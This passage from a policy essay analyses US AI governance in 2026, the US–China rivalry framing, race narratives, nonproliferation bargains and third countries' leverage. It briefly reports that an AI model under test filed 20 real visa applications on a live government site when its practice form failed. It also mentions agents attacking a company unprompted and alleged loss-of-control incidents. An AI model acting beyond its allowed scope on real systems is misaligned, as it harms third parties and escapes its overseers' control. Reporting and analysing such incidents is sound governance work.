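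The announcement put American leadership first, and so did Clayton, who clearly stated the rivalry argument. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as telling the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to deal with the other risks. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that the project had no visible role for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks.

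The Force's 120-day period began when it adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, so its deadline falls around 12 February 2027. At that meeting, the members commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. According to the White House, they discussed no new laws or rules. The Force does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026.

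### Signs of a tougher line

Its leaders soon sounded less relaxed. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the live one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the Force then announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process. The leaders added that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility.

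Clayton went further on television on 17 October. He said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack. MeriTalk (2026) reported that the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety. The FTC was also preparing for legal action over unsafe products.

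Under a duty to report, a company that kept quiet would be breaking the law, which would be a real change from self-policing. But so far the duty is only under consideration, and it may not be imposed. The day after the Force's first meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents during training. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the country still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

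The Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, set up in a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November, is harder to classify. It coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommends enforcement priorities and acts as the department's contact with the Force. Its stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud or other unlawful acts (National Law Review, 2026). That covers much misuse of AI, but the memorandum describes the unit mainly as a way to protect American leadership in the technology. The unit is also meant to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an AI case or bring charges, which could slow them down.

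The Force met on 12 November and urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, described this as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents and as a turn away from October's threats. Other accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, wrote that the relief was for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack had overwhelmed, and CNA mentioned providers of critical infrastructure. The episode is weak evidence of inconsistency because, if only victims get relief, the Force can limit a hacked bank's liability and still punish the developer whose agent did the hacking.

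American states have acted despite federal restraint. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over 80 incidents in which the company had allegedly lost control of its systems. Several states have also passed laws that require safety plans or incident reports, and Illinois requires audits. A forecast of light regulation based only on the White House would miss these actions, although no single state can run export controls or negotiate with Beijing.

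### What a shock might change

Those who expect control reply that what a government does in calm periods doesn't predict what it will do after a shock. Herd expected legislators to write new laws quickly in a crisis. Forethought expected that the government might similarly delay its own use of AI for years, then rush to adopt it after a conspicuous failure, with less time for testing. Events in the spring of 2026 support this view. Trump had begun his term by freeing AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public as too dangerous, his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the strongest models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order on Anthropic's models came the following month.

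The autumn of 2026 is a problem for this reply because it wasn't calm. AI agents had attacked a company without being told to, and the president responded with one page of voluntary commitments. Supporters can say that the shock was too small, but unless they say beforehand how large a shock is enough, no amount of light regulation could count against their view.

They would have a stronger case if they argued that the kind of shock matters. With Mythos, the concern was who might obtain a dangerous tool, and in June officials responded by cutting off foreigners' access. Officials mostly left American companies in charge after the runaway agents, when the concern was how those companies run their own tests. This difference is what we would expect if the rivalry argument is right. If the pattern holds, a foreign or terrorist attack using an American model would bring controls faster than an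 accident inside an American laboratory. But two cases from a single administration are weak evidence for this.

A late response could also be harsh. Forethought doubted that agencies would have enough AI experts of their own in a crisis, so it recommended preparing emergency teams of experts that the government could borrow. Without them, officials who act late will have to rely on the companies' advice or on blunt orders like the one BIS sent in June.

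## The case for analysing AI through the United States and China

American officials and executives who argue against strict rules at home nearly always name China as the rival. They treat AI policy as a contest between the two countries (the US–China frame), which is partly rhetoric, but there is a serious argument for it. The United States and China have most of the developers and hardware at the frontier, and neither can limit advanced AI for long if the other won't.

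People who use the US–China frame often fail to distinguish three claims: that the two states lead in AI, that they are racing each other, and that only they matter. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the evidence for the first is much better than for the other two.

### Two states in front

Herd chose these two governments partly because they lead in AI, and the available figures support this. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of, and China about 15%. Epoch's list covered only a minority of the world's clusters, and owners can often keep theirs off such a list, so these shares are rough. Both sets of figures also predate the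 models that governments were arguing about in 2026.

On those figures, the United States had about five times as much compute as China, yet Abiri put the performance gap between their systems at only two percent. The gap may look small because the tests are too easy to separate the best models. Chinese developers may also get more out of each chip, or learn a good deal from American models. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States still has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

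Defenders of the US–China framing also care about which governments can make a frontier developer obey. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic is an American example. In China, regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder had criticised them. A promise from either government to restrain AI could therefore change what the leading developers do, while a country with no frontier developer gives up little by making the same promise and has little effect on AI development.

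The best argument for analysing AI through the United States and China is that each government has something like a veto over any lasting limit on frontier AI. If Washington stopped the largest training runs and Beijing did not, Chinese developers would catch up, perhaps within months, and American politicians would come under enormous pressure to lift the ban. The same would happen in reverse. Agreement between the two governments might still not be enough, because a developer could move its training to a third country or someone could steal the weights.

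### Why third place might count for nothing

Some people hold a stronger version of the frame, in which a country that isn't close to the frontier of AI has no real influence at all. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the belief behind it the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems eventually do most of the work of AI research. Better AI then speeds up further research, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader also uses its systems to design weapons, such as missile defences that can defeat a nuclear strike, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. It can then disarm every rival with little loss to itself.

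If all of that is right, a country with a respectable national laboratory in third place will end up as exposed as a country with none, and the only interesting question is which of the front-runners finishes first.

Each step is open to doubt. Research might be held up by a shortage of chips or electricity that better software can't fix quickly, although proponents reply that AI would speed up chip production too. The doctrine also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an extinction doctrine, which holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI, so winning the race would not benefit the winner. They describe a third group who expect AI to take over a large share of human work without letting any one state overpower the rest. On this view, a country that uses AI well, or makes a part that everyone needs, could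 have a lot of influence without training a frontier model.

The strong version of the US–China framing depends on a forecast about AI that nobody can yet check, but the weaker version, that no limit will last without both Washington and Beijing, does not.

### A bargain modelled on the nuclear treaty

Two leading states might also decide to keep everyone else out. Herd gets this idea from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it despite their rivalry. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and in return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian material stays in civilian use.

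In Herd's version, the United States and China would agree to stop other states and private groups from acquiring AGI. In return, they would promise those others a share of the wealth from AGI's inventions. He expects this promise to be fairly easy to keep, because a country whose economy is growing explosively can afford to give a lot away, and because keeping it would help the two countries in the short term by giving others less reason to resist.

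The enforcement Herd describes is much harsher than the nuclear treaty's. It includes AI-aided surveillance, breaking into other countries' software and, if necessary, "surgical force". He thinks it could work because American and Chinese intelligence services and precision weapons are so far ahead of the rest of the world's. He admits it is uncertain how much spying and violence other countries would tolerate. He also has no equivalent of the nuclear inspectors, whom most governments accept because they belong to an international body and follow agreed rules.

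No one enforces the two leaders' promise to share with governments that give up AGI, either. As AI improves, the leaders can police everyone else more easily, and everyone else finds it harder to hold them to that promise. Herd recognises half of this problem, warning that the threat of centralised power grows as enforcement gets easier. He describes his hope that the leaders would share as uncertainty rather than optimism. A government asked to give up AGI on those terms might reasonably want something immediately, such as chips on its own soil or a veto over how the leaders use their systems.

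The two leaders would also have to trust each other. Herd doesn't say what would stop either from cheating, though Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of mutual sabotage might. Herd thinks the bargain is possible only if the two governments start early enough, and that it would be harder if AGI needed little compute. If research in many countries reaches a similar level, all of their governments would have to agree to the bargain.

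The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. Almost every country joined the treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept building weapons against each other for about two decades after signing. Two states can evidently race each other and still cooperate to exclude others, which supports Herd's case, but it also means such a bargain wouldn't necessarily slow the leaders down.

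Aschenbrenner has proposed a similar exchange, but in the passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wants the United States to offer it to China and other adversaries once it is clear that America will win. These countries would accept nonproliferation and safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would stay out of their affairs. China would therefore be one of the countries restrained, rather than helping to restrain others as in Herd's version.

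Aschenbrenner hopes the offer would prevent a final attempt to sabotage Western projects. But if China expects the offer only after it has lost, it has a strong reason to try sabotage earlier. Amadori and colleagues also note that people who favour this route don't confidently predict that the American side will win, and tend to present the route as something democracies must attempt.

### The dialogue of autumn 2026

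The two governments did begin talking about AI in 2026, though about something much smaller. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first dialogue in September, during trade negotiations in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Bessent then said that officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months and that the two sides had agreed on a line for reporting AI incidents, as 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported on 21 September.

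On 25 September, the week of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The next day China's State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Apart from the name, the two texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, super intelligence, but the Chinese text used "AI".

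Neither text limits what anyone may build or mentions keeping AI from other countries. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. McGuire thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the US–China relationship would allow.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's runaway agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would want to know quickly whether it was under attack. But Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably employ technical staff to handle the communication. The United States did not have such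 a reporting system when the channel was announced, and the Super Intelligence Force was still only considering one in October, so American officials might not know about an incident in time to warn Beijing.

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new US–China AI dialogue mechanism would first meet, and the ministry referred him to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that by mid-November both sides had confirmed a round for the 27th. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Whether the officials met on the 27th is unconfirmed.

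Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

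The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, the state news agency, that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry named no limits on military systems, and that Bessent didn't say whether a commander would have to approve each strike or just the operation as a whole. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent described something broader, but so far his description is an American official's account of a private conversation.

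Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In Shenzhen that same week, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two remarks are just about compatible if he meant national rules, but a jointly enforced nonproliferation regime would be hard to reconcile with his opposition to globalist regulation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

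The US rule on remote access to chips also came out that week, on 16 November. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The Treasury also leads the American side of the dialogue. On the day of the summit, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed recent American trade measures aimed at China (Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*). Still, neither side cancelled the meeting. The Cold War treaty came out of a similar mixture of hostility and contact, though that contact eventually produced a text that both sides signed.

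### What China restricts

American controls get most of the attention because the US government publishes them and law firms explain them to clients. China also imposes restrictions, but often through informal instructions that outsiders learn about from unnamed officials and executives. The evidence below is uneven, and most of it dates from before 2026.

The clearest legal control is on technology exports. In August 2020 China added several AI techniques, including personalised recommendation, to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. The United States was then trying to force the sale of the video app TikTok, whose recommendation algorithm came from its Chinese parent, so the change gave Beijing a say in the deal. It shows that China will use export law to keep AI software from Americans when it has a reason to, but not how the licensing system treats a frontier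 language model.

China's travel restrictions on AI experts seem to be informal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and their meetings afterwards. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. The instruction has a similar purpose to the American rule on deemed exports. It is unclear how many people it covers or what happens to those who ignore it.

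China has also discouraged its companies from buying American chips, despite being short of them. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. By November 2026 the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence, and Bessent said there had been a "paucity" of orders because China was trying to build its own chips. He added that the Chinese were probably many years behind.

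Bessent's account fits the earlier pressure on buyers, but he is defending American policy and gave no figures. Weak orders don't prove that Beijing has banned the chip. They might come from a government instruction, companies' fear of depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, or conditions attached to the American licences.

There is very little evidence about how the Chinese government would treat open weights. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba published the weights of leading models in 2025, and the government evidently let them, but that is weak evidence of what it would do with a model it considered dangerous or militarily valuable. It already licenses the export of recommendation algorithms, so it could probably find grounds to stop a model's weights from being offered for download. This would affect many users outside China whom American companies turn away and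 who could otherwise run a Chinese model.

### Leading, racing and mattering

The claim that the United States and China lead in AI is the safest of the three. Critics can dispute the percentages, but hardly the order. Leadership can change, though, and defenders of the US–China framing sometimes write as if it were permanent.

Whether the two countries are racing depends on what each is trying to do. Senior American officials say openly that they mean to stay ahead, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China's aims are harder to read. If Beijing thought that the first country to reach AGI would win everything within a few years, it would presumably want every good chip it could get, including the H200. Passing up those chips to build a domestic industry makes more sense for a government that expects a long competition or cares more about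 independence than about being first, though it could also be a mistake or a bargaining position. One country can race by itself, and its haste is dangerous even if, as some critics argue, the race is largely a story that Americans tell.

The weakest claim is that only the two states matter, and the frame's own supporters undercut it. Herd's bargain is meant to stop other countries from building AGI, which would be pointless if they never could, though he gives them no say in the terms. The US government also behaves as though it needs countries other than China. In November 2026 it signed an agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Asked about it, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common property of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive "small circles". Beijing has an interest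 in making that objection to an American group. But a nonproliferation deal between two governments would be even more exclusive, and China would have to explain to the countries it has been courting why it had joined one.

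## The case that the US–China frame misleads and leaves others out

Critics of the US–China frame make two complaints that people often treat as one. Some say that the two countries aren't really racing, or at least that China isn't. Others say that the frame leaves out governments and companies that could change the outcome. Either complaint could be right without the other, since China might have no interest in a race and still be one of only two states that matter.

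### Who says there is a race

In a book chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, disputes the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and means to turn victory into lasting dominance. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In another passage, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he still calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

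In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write that they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They report that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close and think today's methods probably won't be enough to reach it. The leadership hasn't made AGI a national target. It wants businesses to adopt AI so that the economy can depend less on cheap exports, and its AI+ Initiative promotes this. A 2024 resolution on economic reform, which Xi Jinping helped draft, led to a law promising private companies stronger rights. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke read this as a sign that the state is loosening its control of business, which would be an unusual step before a state-run crash programme.

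They also describe a government that takes the risks seriously. The 2024 resolution proposed a system for overseeing AI security. In February 2025, leading Chinese scientists and policy specialists, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, brings the evidence up to spring 2026. China's AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI. Its five-year plan of March 2026 does, but commits the government only to "explore development paths" for it. The government also hasn't pooled the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require. The last point is the most persuasive, because a government can leave a secret programme out of its published plans but would struggle to hide the data centres.

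The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that it is now Alibaba's primary objective. Transformer replies that these companies have far less to spend than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese companies may still be just as ambitious.

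### Who benefits from the story

Transformer traces the American fear of losing to China back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That ambition is much vaguer than racing to superintelligence, but China did state it publicly.

American companies soon found uses for the US–China frame. The same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests on powerful models. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's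 2025 AI Action Plan, including in support of looser copyright rules. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Wang's company had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

These are good reasons to be suspicious, but they don't show that the story is false, because people who profit from warning about a threat may still be right about it. Transformer accepts that some people telling the story sincerely believe it. Politicians from both parties tell it, as well as executives. Besides Cruz, a Republican, Abiri quotes the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell, who said at a hearing in May 2025 that "we want to win against China".

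American officials also disagree about what winning would mean. Senior Biden officials feared that China would reach AGI first, so they tried to keep advanced chips from it. Several of Trump's advisers didn't expect AGI soon. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that America would win if the world ran on American technology, which is an argument for selling more chips. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, objects that the government treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. The competition for customers that Sacks described has no finish line. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, so the United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country racing to superintelligence.

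The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two races, one between the superpowers and another among about five companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the only race to AGI is among American companies, which use the fear of a Chinese AGI to justify it. Their view is probably too simple, given what the Chinese executives say they want, but it explains why the American companies would hurry even if China stopped competing.

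### How a race could go wrong

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't yet seem to be racing, and argue that the United States would be foolish to provoke it. They see three dangers.

One is simply that the United States could lose. At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees which.

Another danger is war. Governments can count a rival's missiles more easily than they can measure its AI, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. Faster weapons would leave less time to think in a crisis, and a government might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, its rival might attack first. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more dangerous.

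Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a government would start such a war. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and officials who have never seen superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. If that disbelief prevents war, the race story does harm even before anyone builds superintelligence, because it leads officials to believe that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Warnings about superintelligence, including theirs, might have the same effect.

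The third danger is that people lose control of the AI. Rendall and colleagues say that unsafe AGI is faster and easier to build than safe AGI, so anyone intent on being first has a reason to neglect safety. A race also makes developers more secretive and leaves less room for joint research. When several developers compete, the least cautious one may determine how much risk everyone faces.

Aschenbrenner uses this danger to argue for racing. If the United States is far enough ahead, he says, it can use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan needs a lot to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. It would also have to be willing to use its lead for safety, and they say the Trump administration has shown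 little concern for the problem. They would rather that governments share safety solutions with their rivals, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### How the story could make itself true

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. American officials announce a race and restrict chips. Chinese officials conclude that the United States means to dominate China, so those who want faster development gain influence at the expense of those who want caution. China then spends more, and American officials take this as proof that they were right.

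A little evidence supports the middle of this chain. The first line of the AI Action Plan describes the United States as racing for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules, though that is only one remark at one meeting. The Bennett School of Public Policy's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) gives the same general warning. In it, the war historian Lawrence Freedman says that domestic pressures can trap states in a competition as much as real strategic need can.

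If the warning is right, the evidence that China isn't racing will become less reliable the longer American officials talk about a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described Chinese policy in 2025, before Beijing had time to react to the talk that has continued since.

Defenders of the race story also say that China's intentions matter less than its abilities. The Chinese government could decide next month to pursue AGI, but the United States would take years to build the chips and power stations needed to respond. If a private company in China got there first, the government could take over its work. American planners can't assume that Beijing wouldn't, whatever the AI+ Initiative's stated goals.

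This is a sound reason to watch China closely and guard against surprises, but a poor reason to cut back on safety, because Chinese planners can make the same argument with better evidence. They face a rival with far more compute, whose officials openly say they intend to dominate. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself out of caution and the other sees that as a threat.

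### Who else can change the outcome

Correcting the race story still leaves out every country except the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues presume that any race would be between those two, although they cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. That survey is old, and hardly any of those projects could now pay for a frontier model. Better candidates for inclusion have other kinds of influence.

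The makers of chips and chip-making machines can delay everyone else. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) describes cutting off access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits, as the most potent move in American strategy against China. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines, so the United States needs the Dutch government's cooperation. Taiwan has similar leverage over the finished chips. Neither government is entirely free to choose, since ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons.

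Countries that host data centres decide who gets the land and electricity, and how closely to vet the tenants. The Middle East Institute describes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as investing in their own AI industries. According to Transcend's *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative*, several Southeast Asian states have become a route for advanced chips to reach China. Malaysia also does back-end work for American chip companies, so it has something to offer both the United States and China.

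If winning means that the world runs on American technology, as Sacks says, then foreign buyers, including allied governments and their companies, decide who wins. A country that can lose access to an American model overnight may prefer a Chinese open-weight model or one of its own. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* expects middle powers (states with significant influence in AI, other than the US and China) and technology companies that want open markets to try to build systems outside the rivalry.

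How Washington treats these countries depends on whether it sees its race with China as military or economic. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government preparing for war will keep its best systems away from third countries, for fear that they will smuggle chips or let spies into their data centres, while a government that wants economic supremacy has to sell to them. Knowing that the US is competing with China is therefore not enough to predict which policy it will choose.

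The US–China frame also leaves out other rivals. Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has himself named Russia, Iran and North Korea. They are unlikely to train a frontier model soon, but they could steal one or use an open-weight model for cyberattacks. An agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't bind them. Rendall and colleagues note that handing nuclear decisions to AI may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union set a precedent in the Cold War by building a partly automatic launch system.

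Companies' interests don't neatly match those of any country. Companies choose what to train, where to put their data centres and whether to publish the weights. They also lobby against each other, as when Anthropic called for tighter chip controls and Nvidia called the controls misguided. The order of June 2026 showed that a government can overrule a developer, but it can do so only after it knows what the developer has built.

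### The countries without a seat

Most governments take no part in the prominent initiatives outside the UN that write rules for AI. In 2024, the UN advisory body's *Governing AI for Humanity* examined seven of these initiatives. Of the UN's 193 members, seven had joined all of them, 68 had joined some, and 118, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, had joined none. A press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* warned that most people risk having AI's effects imposed on them "without their having any say".

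The count shows who gets invited to meetings, which is only loosely related to power over AI. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so only G7 members could have joined all seven. China couldn't, though it has more influence over frontier AI than most of the countries that did. The advisory body also left out a recommendation by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, and two General Assembly resolutions, although poorer countries have a voice in both UNESCO and the Assembly.

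The UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with an equal seat for every government. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help to develop and use AI themselves) first, while most of the other groups put safety first. This suggests that many of the governments left out of the US–China frame probably want better access to AI more than they want to restrain it, which an analysis of only US and Chinese fears will miss.

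### The same scenario with two states and with three

A hypothetical example shows when the actors left out of the US–China frame matter. State A has 100 units of compute and State B has 20, because A makes the only good chips and refuses to sell them to B. Training a frontier model takes 60 units. If no one else is involved, B is 40 units short and A is safely ahead.

The example can also include a third state, C. In one version, C has bought chips from A, owns 60 units of compute and rents them to anyone. In another, C owns no compute but makes a machine that every advanced chip factory needs.

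| Question | Only A and B | C rents out compute | C makes the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A's chip ban keep B from training a frontier model? | Yes | Only if C turns B away | Yes at first; later, only if C refuses to sell B the machine |
| If A and B agree to stop training such models, where must inspectors go? | A and B | A, B and C | A and B, and later any country that has bought the machine |
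| Can anyone outside A slow A down? | Only B, by agreement or by force | Still only B | C, though it would take years |

When C rents out compute, B can train its model there without owning any more chips. A has to persuade C to turn B away, or stop selling to C as well and lose those sales. An agreement between A and B is no longer enough, because either can obey it at home and break it in C. Even if neither cheats, each has grounds to suspect the other as long as C keeps inspectors out, and C can demand a lot in return for letting them in.

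When C makes the machine, C can slow A too, which a two-player analysis can't account for. The effect would be delayed because A's existing chips would keep working. But C could push both rivals towards an agreement that neither had proposed by refusing to sell to any country that won't accept inspectors.

C's power has limits in both versions. A country that only rents out compute can't stop A from training a model at home, and if ten other countries offer the same service, A and B can ignore it. A country that makes the only machine is much harder to replace, but A could still threaten it with tariffs or stop protecting it.

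The Gulf states and Malaysia host data centres, and the Netherlands makes the machines used to manufacture chips. Washington seems to have considered the role of such countries, since its November 2026 rule targets data centres in third countries.

### When two players are enough

Defenders of the US–China frame reply that the other states are too far behind to matter. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2025) ranks the United States and China at the top, above the middle powers, because only those two have "end-to-end capability", from research and infrastructure to commercial products. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that all countries other than the United States and China together held about a tenth of the compute in known large clusters. That share is split among so many countries that most are orders of magnitude behind.

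Defenders of the US–China frame cite correct figures for domestic compute, but those figures measure only which countries can train the largest models. They miss countries that can stop others from training them, such as the Netherlands, which has very little compute of its own.

Their other reply is better. They say that a two-player model is a simplification, and that nobody who uses one believes the other countries don't exist. Economists also leave most of the world out of their models. This reply is fair as long as adding the missing countries wouldn't change the answer. In the invented case, adding them didn't affect whether A could train a model at home, but it did determine whether A's chip ban would last.

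The US–China frame explains the difficulty of agreeing on global AI rules quite well. Chatham House, a British research institute, says that competition between the two dominant powers has stalled talks on governing AI. It argues that the United States has no reason to let a treaty constrain its industry when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights and training methods. Having many more countries sign would not remove either obstacle.

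But policymakers also act on these models. Verity Harding, who runs the Cambridge project behind the Bennett School's collection, thinks competition between countries is inevitable but complains that arms-race language encourages nationalism and sidelines countries like Britain. Officials who picture only two players will tend to negotiate with one other government and merely inform the rest. Herd's bargain is designed this way, with two states deciding who else may have AGI.

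Other countries may not cooperate with a US–China agreement on AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that at the General Assembly in September 2026, Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Pakistan has little power to block such an agreement, but a country with data centres to rent might make the same complaint, and the US and China would need its permission to send in inspectors.

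## The US restrictions on frontier models in 2026

In June 2026, three months before Pakistan complained about gatekeeping, the US Commerce Department barred every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models. The law firm HSF Kramer describes the ban as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI. Officials had spent the spring setting up a much milder policy, and they withdrew the ban after 18 days. People can cite the episode as evidence that governments will take control of advanced AI or that they will act inconsistently.

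### Voluntary testing and Executive Order 14409

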